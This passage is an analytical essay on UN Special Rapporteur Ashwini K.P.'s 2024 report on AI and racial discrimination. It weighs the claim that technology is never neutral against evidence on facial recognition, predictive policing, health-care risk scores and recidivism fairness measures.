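# Ashwini K.P. on biased data, generative AI and the claim that technology is never neutral

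## The report and its claim that technology is never neutral

Ashwini K.P. is an Indian political scientist and a campaigner for the rights of Dalits, the people whom the Hindu caste system once ranked as untouchable. Since November 2022 she has been the United Nations Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism. A Special Rapporteur is an independent, unpaid expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject. In her 2024 report on artificial intelligence to the Council, *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance*, she argues that most people assume technology is objective and neutral, and that this assumption is allowing AI to perpetuate racial discrimination. Her argument combines a claim about technology with a claim about what people believe, and the two need different evidence.

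### The office and the making of the report

The Wire reported at her appointment that she was the first Asian and the first Indian in the post, which was vacant because E. Tendayi Achiume, a Zambian law professor, had resigned before her term ended. Ashwini K.P. still held the post in October 2026, when *UN Special Rapporteur on racism accuses Canada of scapegoating foreign students* (Hindustan Times, 2026) covered one of her statements.

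The rapporteur can visit countries whose governments invite her, usually about two a year, according to *Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism*, a guide from Northeastern University's Center for Global Law and Justice. She can write to a government about an alleged violation, urgently if harm is imminent, and she reports to the Council and the UN General Assembly. She cannot rule on individual complaints or order a state to remedy a violation. The 2024 report does not bind governments or companies, so its influence depends on its argument and evidence.

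The Council asks the rapporteur for a report every year, and she chose AI as the topic for this one. Her office invited governments, civil society groups and others to send reflections, lessons and examples of AI's effects on human rights. Media Rights Agenda publicised the invitation, which had a deadline of 31 March 2024. Law clinics at Harvard and Stanford, together with Stanford's Center for Racial Justice, helped with research and analysis. According to Stanford University (2024), ten of its students worked for four weeks on a memo about AI in education, which went into the final text.

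The report surveys published studies, journalism and submissions, and contains no measurements of its own. Ashwini K.P. calls her examples "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and also "clear evidence" that AI already contributes to racial discrimination. Both descriptions can be right, since one well-documented case is enough to show that discrimination happens. The examples don't show how often it happens, and people who send examples to a rapporteur on racism have little reason to write about systems that worked fairly.

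### Whose sentence it is, and what it denies

The 2024 report takes the words "technology is never neutral" from Achiume's *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020), written when she held the same office as Ashwini K.P. Achiume argues that technology reflects the values and interests of the people who influence its design and use, and that a society's structures of inequality fundamentally shape it. Her footnote refers to a page of *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, so the idea was nearly forty years old when the 2024 report appeared. According to Gulf Times' *Develop AI regulatory frameworks to ensure rights, inclusion of marginalised, says expert* (2025), Ashwini K.P. told a conference on AI and human rights in Doha on 27 May 2025 that technology is never neutral, and repeated the rest of Achiume's sentence word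 for word.

"Neutral" can mean at least four things here. A technology might carry no values of its own, so that any good or harm comes only from how people use it (the neutral-tool view). It might apply the same rule to everyone. It might produce equal results across groups. Or it might be independent of the society that made it, as people sometimes imagine mathematics is.

An example of Winner's shows how these differ. He argued in 1980 that Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads, deliberately made the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. The philosopher Boaz Miller acknowledges in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that historians have disputed the story, but it works as an illustration even if Moses had no such intent. The height limit is the same for every vehicle, but its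 results are unequal because car owners get through and bus passengers do not. In Winner's account, the height was a product of one society and its prejudices. Whether the bridge itself embodies a racist value is a further question, which philosophers still debate.

Achiume's sentence means that no technology is free of values or separate from society. Whether technologies produce equal results is a different question, and evidence can only show how often they don't. Achiume illustrates the sentence with a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms, many of which were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. This is a serious finding, but because it applies to many algorithms rather than all, it cannot show that technology never produces equal results.

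Neither rapporteur denies that a system can apply one rule alike to everyone. They deny that this is good enough. Achiume rejects a "colour-blind" approach because it treats people the same even where history has left them in different situations, and Ashwini K.P. endorses her position. (A slip in the 2024 conclusions has Achiume calling *for* a colour-blind approach, a few lines after stating correctly that she urged governments to reject one.)

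Much of the legal case depends only on the claim that technology can have discriminatory results. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, the treaty on which Ashwini K.P. mainly relies, covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent or origin that have the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. She concludes that a state has a duty to act whether or not anyone intended the discrimination. A government could accept all of this and still consider software a neutral tool.

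### Systemic racism and the four routes

Ashwini K.P. wants lawmakers to judge AI in terms of systemic racism, which she defines using an earlier UN document. Under that definition, systemic racism is an interlocking set of "laws, policies, practices and attitudes" in government, business and society that together produce discrimination, exclusion or preference based on race, colour, descent or national or ethnic origin. The discrimination may be direct or indirect, deliberate or not, and may exist in law or only in practice. Indirect discrimination here means that a rule unjustifiably disadvantages a group without mentioning it.

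Under this definition, systemic racism doesn't require anyone involved to be racist. The definition also describes a combination, so a single program can contribute to systemic racism without amounting to it. This helps explain how disadvantage at school might carry over into a job application and then a loan decision. But the definition gives no way to divide the harm among the parts, so any one program's contribution is hard to measure.

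AI joins this system, on her account, by four routes:

- **Data:** developers train systems on examples that leave some groups out or that record past unequal treatment, and the outputs can then feed into later data.
- **Design:** designers choose variables, thresholds or measures of success that disadvantage a group, even where the data are perfectly representative.
- **Deliberate misuse:** governments and others use AI in order to discriminate.
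- **Lack of accountability:** nobody can see how a system reached its decision, so the people it harms struggle to prove discrimination or obtain a remedy.

It seems better to treat lack of accountability as a reason why harms from data, design and misuse last than as a similar source of harm, because secrecy does not by itself make a decision differ by race.

The report's examples of deliberate misuse do little to support its claim that technology is never neutral. Ashwini K.P. cites reports of police forces using AI to watch and overpolice particular communities, and describes political actors generating text, images and video to manipulate opinion along racial lines. Someone who believes technology is a neutral tool can accept all these cases, because people with bad intentions would misuse even a neutral tool. A police force that sets out to target a minority doesn't need to believe its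 software is objective, though it may benefit if other people do. Such cases matter a great deal to a government deciding what to ban, but the evidence against the neutral-tool view has to come from systems whose data or design leads them to discriminate even when the people using them mean no harm.

### The argument, premise by premise

Ashwini K.P. does not lay her reasoning out in steps, but it seems to need these:

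1. Racism structures the societies in which people build and use AI.
2. Developers build AI from those societies' data and through their own choices.
3. AI therefore reproduces racism unless someone corrects it.
4. Belief in the neutrality of technology keeps people from correcting it.

Ashwini K.P. takes the opening premise, about society, largely from earlier UN work and does not argue for it at length. The rest of the argument depends on a more specific claim, that racism has affected the records and choices behind a particular system. That will be easier to show for arrests in an American city than for crop forecasts. It will also vary by country, and she concedes that most attention to discrimination by AI has gone to the global North.

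#### Does a social origin give a technology values?

Almost everyone accepts that developers build AI from a society's data and by making choices, but people disagree about what follows from that. A chess program also has a social origin, yet it would be odd to look for racism in its moves.

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gives the fullest defence of the neutral-tool view in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if artifacts contained values in any non-trivial sense, we could identify those values empirically from the artifacts. Since we cannot, he concludes that artifacts contain values only trivially or not at all. Pitt asks his reader to point to the value in a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses. The reader can point to the clearance, but that is one measurement among others, such as the depth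 of the roadbed, and nothing marks it as racist. He also asks whose values an object would hold, since a university football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players.

Miller disputes both premises. He argues that a value can be present even if no one can identify it. Winner's bridges, if the story is true, worked because people did not notice what they were for. Miller also thinks we can often identify the value. Under his test, an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively and those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars that stop homeless people from lying down are an example.

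The Belgian philosopher Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees that technology can carry values but finds Miller's replies to Pitt unconvincing. Heyndels argues that Pitt is wrong to describe artifacts in purely physical terms. People make artifacts to do something, so a description that omits an artifact's function leaves out what makes it an artifact. Researchers can establish functions empirically, as biologists do, and use them to identify values. Heyndels also counts harmful functions that nobody intended.

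For AI, that last step matters most. Miller's test works well for a bench, but less well for a face-recognition model that fails on dark skin because its developers used whatever photographs were easiest to get. Convenience is arguably another reasonable justification for that choice. Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so a system that fails it might still embody a value. Heyndels's idea of unintended harmful functions is much closer to what Ashwini K.P. describes.

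The neutral-tool view would also fail if a technology had agency of its own, as the philosopher John Danaher observes in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He attributes the view's appeal to the fact that there has always been a human to share the praise or blame. But a machine with agency need not share the preferences of the society around it, so his point adds little support to the claim about racism.

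None of these arguments shows that technology is never neutral. The strong form of the neutral-tool view holds that artifacts *cannot* embody moral values, so one possible counterexample defeats it, and Heyndels points out that critics can accept that some technologies are value-free. The arguments support the weaker claim that technology can carry values. That claim seems right, and it is probably all that Ashwini K.P.'s recommendations require. A government that knows an AI system may disadvantage a racial group already has a reason to test it before use, and such testing is one of the main things she asks governments to require.

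#### Does AI make racism worse?

Both rapporteurs say that technology can worsen racism as well as reproduce it. Presenting her findings in 2020, Achiume said that technology "typically makes these inequalities worse", according to UN News' *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*. Ashwini K.P. writes of AI's potential to "perpetuate and deepen" systemic discrimination.

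A technology can reflect a society's inequalities and still slightly reduce them. Showing that it makes them worse requires comparing it with what it replaced, which is often an official with biases of their own. Ashwini K.P. compares human and automated decisions only on the evidence they leave, not on how much they discriminate. She writes that courts can often examine why a person decided as they did, while automated decisions often leave no comparable trail.

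Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues made a comparison of that kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They studied bail in New York City, where judges decide which defendants go home before trial and which wait in jail. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would fail to return to court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied partly on the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others with similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, and compared the outcome with that of stricter judges. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with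 no rise in failures to appear.

The results on race are more relevant to Ashwini K.P.'s argument. When the algorithm ranked defendants by predicted risk alone, it jailed a slightly larger proportion of Black defendants than the judges had. When the researchers required it to release each racial group at the same rate, it jailed fewer Black defendants than the judges and kept nearly all of the gain. This was a simulation, and real judges may ignore or misuse a score. Still, the second result counts against any general claim that automated decisions must be more discriminatory than human ones. It also fits rather well with the premise that AI reproduces racism *unless someone corrects it*, since the improvement came from a deliberate correction that took race into account. The study supports Achiume's objection to colour-blind methods more than it supports her use of "typically".

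"Typically" is a claim about frequency, which one study of bail can neither confirm nor refute. AI could worsen discrimination in some settings, because a flawed program can affect every court that uses it, while a prejudiced judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. Achiume warns of discrimination on an unprecedented scale. But correcting the program can also improve decisions in every court that uses it.

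#### Do people believe that technology is neutral?

The report's thesis depends on the premise that people believe technology is neutral, and this premise has the least support. Ashwini K.P. calls the assumption of neutrality "pervasive" in her conclusions but gives no source. Earlier she quotes Achiume, who writes that the public tends to see technology as neutral and that "some have pointed out" the same of its producers. Achiume cites research on the AI industry for the claim that misplaced faith in the neutrality of numbers has contributed to discriminatory outcomes, but that research doesn't show what officials or the public think.

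Miller calls neutrality "a common platitude" among the public and technology developers but cites no survey data. Heyndels gives examples of people asserting it, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer, and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that no algorithm is good or evil in itself. These examples show that some educated people see technology as a neutral tool, but not that anyone thinks algorithms treat racial groups fairly, which is a different belief and more likely to stop people from checking for bias. The surveys that exist suggest the public is divided. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of American adults thought computer programs would always reflect some human bias, while 40 percent thought programs could make decisions without it.

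Even if the belief that technology is neutral is common, it may not be what prevents correction. Heyndels plausibly notes that developers can use this view to evade responsibility, but someone who thinks that only uses matter still has good reason to regulate uses. Achiume herself offers a rival explanation when she writes that profitable products can produce racial discrimination without any racist intention. A company may know that its system performs worse for some groups and sell it anyway because fixing it costs money, and telling that company that technology is never neutral would not change its decision.

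The governments that responded when Ashwini K.P. presented the report on 8 July 2024 did not defend neutrality either. The European Union's *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of racism* (2024) accepts that faulty data, poor design and deliberate misuse can contribute to racial discrimination. It offers the EU's new AI Act as a response but does not mention the exceptions for policing and border control that she had criticised. Australia said it was "deeply concerned" in a statement from its foreign ministry (DFAT), *56th Session of the Human Rights Council* (2024), and called for representative data and diverse development teams. Brazil, speaking for Latin American states, stressed the need for data broken down by group, according to *HRC56* (2024), a summary by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR). Diplomats tend to be polite in these sessions,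 and their statements reveal little about what the officials who buy and run these systems believe.

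## Unrepresentative data, biased records and feedback loops

Ashwini K.P. discusses unrepresentative training sets together with records that reflect past unequal treatment, but the two problems need different fixes. If a face-matching system was trained on too few dark-skinned faces, its developers can usually collect more. Adding ten more years of arrest records won't correct a crime-prediction system trained on data from a district that police watched too closely, because the new records from that district will repeat the error.

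One of her examples has both faults. She cites research on police image databases in the United States, where face recognition was more likely to single out people of African descent by mistake. She attributes this to the software making more errors on their faces and the databases holding too many of their photographs. Adding Black faces to the training data might reduce the errors, but adding them to the police database would increase them, because the software could wrongly pick anyone in it.

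### Facial recognition

The best-known study of this problem is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale. They tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The programs mislabelled up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

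Ashwini K.P. cites the study as showing that developers train such programs on overwhelmingly white male faces. However, Buolamwini and Gebru measured the makeup of two public benchmarks, sets of images used to compare systems. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other, and in the second, lighter-skinned women outnumbered lighter-skinned men. The companies' own training data may have had a similar skew, but the benchmarks cannot show that.

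She also concludes that underrepresented groups are more likely to be "erroneously matched". Matching a face to a name is a different task from guessing a person's gender, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) treats the two as separate lines of research. It also describes later experiments in which skin type by itself had a minimal effect on gender labelling.

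Better evidence on matching comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which produced the 2019 review that Achiume cited. NIST found large gaps between groups in false positives, where the software takes two different people for the same person. The gaps were smaller for false negatives, where the software fails to recognise someone, and these rates often differed by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. If their developers had used more East Asian faces in training, that would fit the idea that training data matter. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underrepresentation in training data as one possible cause, and adds that false positives occur mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, even in flawless photographs.

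The gap has persisted despite large improvements in accuracy. In a June 2026 presentation, *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother gave one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm mistook two Polish men for the same person about once in 24,000 comparisons and two Ghanaian men about once in 1,550, about 15 times as often.

When a face is searched against a whole database, a group's false positive rate can depend on how many of its members the database holds, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives one example in which the rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, another in which it is about 19 times higher for West African women, and a third in which the difference is no more than threefold. But the test database held 94,115 East Asian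 women, 27,994 East European women and only 10,675 West African women. If false matches come almost entirely from a person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, correcting for size lowers the first gap to roughly 60 times and raises the second to roughly 50 times. This crude correction suggests that the raw figures overstate the gap for East Asian women and understate it for West African women.

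British tests avoid this problem by using a balanced database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a match if the score is above a threshold.

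| Group | False positives at threshold 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.8 | Correct matches at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

The figure for Black people as a whole combines very different results for women and men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all false positives in every group, but the software then missed more of the people it should have found, and it missed Black people most often.

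A false positive puts people already in the database at risk of becoming suspects. The laboratory notes that the choice of whom to search for can affect them more than the algorithm's bias does. When it gave each group equal weight in the searches, at a looser threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 percent of the top wrong candidates. When it weighted the searches to match arrests, their share fell to 9 percent, though they accounted for only about 1 percent of the arrests it used. White men accounted for 69 percent of those arrests and 29 percent of the wrong candidates.

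Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every possible match. The tested Cognitec software dates from 2020, and the company has updated it several times since, as Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Buying newer software was therefore probably at least part of the remedy. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which it says has accurate settings with no significant difference between groups.

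The case does not fit well with the thesis that discrimination continues because people believe technology is neutral. Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. If so, they wanted more leads and accepted the bias to get them. Secrecy probably did more harm here than any belief about technology. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said on 5 December 2025 that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, and called this disappointing.

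A test can find "no significant difference" between groups because it recorded too few errors to compare them. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) judged a live street system equitable at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. At that setting only three volunteers set off a false alert, even against a watchlist of 180,000 images. All three were Black or Asian, but three people are too few to tell a real difference from chance. At a threshold of 50, the differences by ethnicity and gender were statistically significant. The low number of false alerts at 55 is more reassuring than the lack of a significant difference, because it suggests that few people of any group would suffer from the system's mistakes.

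### Skin images and the price of more data

Ashwini K.P.'s medical example is a survey of 21 open-access sets of skin-lesion images. The sets held over 100,000 images in total, but far too few of darker skin. Software trained on such unrepresentative data could miss cancers in dark-skinned patients, though the survey didn't measure missed cancers. Ashwini K.P. is suitably cautious, writing that researchers "have suggested" poorer performance on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that nobody can measure a cancer detector's accuracy by skin type without images labelled by skin type. A hospital might therefore have no way of knowing that its software works badly for some of its patients.

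Collecting more images is the obvious fix, but it conflicts with her concern about privacy, which she lists as a third data problem. She warns that companies and agencies sometimes take data from one setting, such as health care, and share it for policing without consent. She thinks the danger is greatest for marginalised racial groups, who are often missing from developers' data. Collecting more images is easier to defend for skin cancer, where better software would help the people who supply them, than for police surveillance, where it might mainly make those people easier to track.

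### Crime records and the patrol loop

Crime records contain only the offences that somebody noticed and wrote down. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024), submitted to Ashwini K.P., describes how Frederick Ludwig Hoffman, in the late 1800s, took the high proportion of Black men in prison as evidence that they were more criminal. Software trained on arrest data can make the same mistake. The Commission notes that deleting race from the data may not prevent it, because people of similar backgrounds often live in the same postcodes.

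Ashwini K.P. argues that predictive policing then creates a feedback loop. The software predicts crime where police have recorded it before, officers patrol there and record new offences, and those offences shape the next prediction. She says such systems can "replicate and deepen" existing disparities. A small example shows the difference between replicating a disparity and deepening it.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in A and 40 in B because they used to patrol A more heavily. From now on, they record ten offences a day in total, split between the districts in proportion to patrols.

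| Where patrols go | New records in ten days (A, B) | Total records (A, B) | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 100, 0 | 160, 40 | 80% |
| In proportion to past records | 60, 40 | 120, 80 | 60% |
| Half to each district | 50, 50 | 110, 90 | 55% |

Sending every patrol to A amplifies the bias. After *t* days A's share is (60 + 10*t*) / (100 + 10*t*), which approaches 100 percent. The same would happen with a starting split of 51 to 49, so even a trivial or accidental difference is enough. Proportional patrols only reproduce the bias, with A keeping its undeserved 60 percent however long they continue. The gap in raw numbers still grows, from 20 offences to 40, which could look like amplification to someone who had only the totals.

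Equal patrols slowly correct the records, because where police look no longer depends on where they looked before. So more crime data can correct biased records, provided police collect the new data differently. Residents' reports of crime could also help, as long as people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

The example leaves out most of what happens in a real city, including any deterrent effect of patrols. Ashwini K.P. cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), which simulates predictive policing in Oakland, California. A simulation can show that a program's rules would produce a loop under certain assumptions, but not whether officers follow the program's suggestions or what they record when they do.

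Her evidence from the field is thinner. A study for the UK government found that labelling an area a crime "hotspot" could prime officers to expect trouble there, making them more likely to stop or arrest people because of bias. This could amplify the disparity in the records rather than just reproduce it. If officers in A recorded a fifth more offences per patrol, proportional patrols would produce 7.2 records there on the first day and 4 in B, and A's share would start to climb. She doesn't say how large the effect is, so it is hard to say how fast. In Uruguay, researchers warned of a risk, rather than reporting a result, that location could stand in for ethnic background in such software.

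Police in New South Wales, Australia, used an algorithm-based tool until 2023 to identify people at risk of offending. Ashwini K.P. writes that its use "reportedly led to" disproportionately many police interactions with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. The Australian Human Rights Commission, in the submission she cites, says only that disproportionately many of them were subject to the tool. Police may have paid them just as much attention before it existed. To show that such software amplifies bias, researchers would need to compare a group's share of police contacts before and after its introduction, preferably alongside a similar area without it. None of her three cases includes that comparison. It seems very likely that these systems can reproduce biased records. Amplification is a plausible danger, but her evidence does not yet show it.

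### Delhi's 2 percent and other doubtful examples

Ashwini K.P. writes that the Delhi Police's facial recognition system was reportedly accurate in only 2 percent of cases, and that it put minorities at disproportionate risk of misidentification and false arrest. Her source is Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan Hyderabad*, a campaign page that cites a news story from August 2018.

The two per cent figure comes from a Delhi High Court hearing on 23 August 2018. NDTV's *2 Percent Accuracy In Delhi Police Facial Recognition Software, Court Told* (2018) reports that the judges suggested using the software to look for women who had disappeared from an illegal placement agency. The police's lawyer, Rahul Mehra, replied that it was "not good" and that "There is only two per cent match." The figure was nearly six years old when the 2024 report appeared. It most naturally means that the software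 found a match for two in every hundred missing people, not that 98 of every hundred matches were wrong. Failing to find a missing person is serious, but it doesn't send an innocent person to jail.

The software does seem to have been bad. A year later, a government ministry told the court that the software sometimes matched missing boys with girls, as Business Standard reported in *HC asks Delhi police to consider upgrading its facial recognition software*. But the Australian Human Rights Commission told Ashwini K.P. that Delhi police had used facial recognition in 2018 to reunite nearly 3,000 children with their parents in four days. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither includes an error rate for suspects.

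The 2 percent figure also does not separate minorities from everyone else. Amnesty's page cites *Gender Shades* for the risk of false identification, but that paper tested how accurately software labelled the gender of African and Nordic politicians. The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology* reports a more relevant fact, that the force treats any match above 80 percent similarity as positive. NIST warns that a similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 80 percent does not mean the match has an 80 percent chance of being right. False positive rates for each community at that threshold would be much better evidence than the 2018 figure.

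When Ashwini K.P. presented her report on 8 July 2024, the Indian diplomat Anupama Singh objected that it contained a "misleading observation" about Indian law enforcement, which appeared to rest on "biased and motivated inputs" and to lack an understanding of the context. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN, Geneva's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 9* (2024) does not identify the observation or give a better figure. If Singh meant the 2 percent claim, India was right about the missing context, but the charge of motivated inputs is weaker because the number came from the Delhi Police's lawyer.

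Ashwini K.P. cites a 2019 study in which people of African descent made up 90 percent of those arrested in Brazilian cities on the basis of facial recognition. The figure covers all of these arrests, whether or not the system identified the right person. A perfectly accurate system would produce the same percentage if 90 percent of the people on the police's wanted list were of African descent. The list might well reflect racist policing, but then the problem would be biased records, which more accurate face matching would not fix.

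The British exam-grading case also involves historical records, but she doesn't describe a racial difference in it. When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams in 2020, teachers predicted their students' grades and the regulator's algorithm adjusted them using each school's past results. It lowered the scores of 40 percent of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and raised the scores of a disproportionate number at fee-paying schools. The government reversed the adjustment after a public outcry. A strong student at a school with weak past results could get a lower grade because of how earlier students had done, which seems unfair whatever the student's race. The adjustment might also have been indirect racial discrimination if minority students were concentrated in the schools it marked down, but she gives no figures by race.

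Her pulse oximeter example shows a difference by skin tone caused by the sensor itself. These devices estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, and during the pandemic they gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin. She places them under AI-enabled devices, although an oximeter can make this error without AI. The example still matters to her argument because any AI system trained on the readings would inherit the error. Collecting more readings from the same devices would not help, even if every group were fully represented and no doctor had treated anyone unfairly. Someone would first have to fix the sensor or correct its readings.

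## Design choices and the people who make them

Some of the bias that concerns Ashwini K.P. comes from design choices and would remain even if the data were "perfectly representative". She describes a tool that advises courts and is designed to minimise new offences. It might recommend longer sentences, because people can't reoffend while they are locked up. Better data would not prevent this, because the recommendation would follow from the goal the designers chose.

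In her main example, a lender wants to know how likely a loan applicant is to default, and a designer uses the applicant's credit score as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of another. Some racial groups tend to have lower credit scores, often as a result of past exclusion. The lender therefore turns down more people from those groups, even though its rule doesn't mention race.

Whether this is indirect discrimination or only an unequal result depends on whether applicants with the same score default equally often whatever their race, which she doesn't discuss. If they do, the score measures risk equally well for everyone, and the lender can at least argue that the disadvantage is justified. But if one group defaults less often than its scores predict, perhaps because its members pay their rent reliably and the score ignores rent, the lender is refusing good customers, and a better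 proxy would help both sides. Her definition of systemic racism covers both cases, but they need different remedies. A designer can fix a bad proxy. If the score is already accurate, the results will stay unequal until society changes or the lender changes its rule.

### Health spending as a proxy for need

Ashwini K.P. also mentions health-care algorithms that use spending as a proxy for medical need, though she gives no figures. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

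The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs for the next year, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so scores based on cost underestimated their need for care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in cost, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

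More records of the same kind would not have helped, because the spending figures were correct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the algorithm would also have passed an ordinary validity check.

To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation used illnesses that nobody could have known about in advance. The researchers also trained new algorithms, still without race. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

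Predicting health instead of cost was less useful for controlling spending. The top group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs under the cost target, but 12.1 percent under the health target. The programme existed partly to save money, so predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer and did not require racist intent.

Human review did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted illness at each score, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

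The choice of variables matters too. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same health data to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 available variables, including race and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients with serious needs and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

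A model can predict crime better with less information. Their explanation compares two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably offended less. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher score, because another arrest is more likely there. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime, provided that the neighbourhood itself has little effect on whether people offend.

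### Recidivism scores and the choice of a fairness measure

Designers also have to decide what it means for a system to be fair. Ashwini K.P. cites a study in which American risk scores reportedly mislabelled people of African descent as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white people. The figures come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an account by the news organisation ProPublica of its 2016 investigation. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The reporters compared its scores with arrests over the next two years in Broward County, Florida.

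| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and is now part of equivant, pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, it called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant adds that the reporters ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Chris Lowenkamp found no evidence of predictive bias by race in the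 same data, according to CJI, the research institute where Bechtel worked.

ProPublica and the company were dividing by different totals, which are easy to confuse. In its reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified. That figure was actually the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest.

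An invented example shows how both sides' figures can be right. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. In each group, a score flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
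| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The score is equally reliable in both groups, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then

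false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

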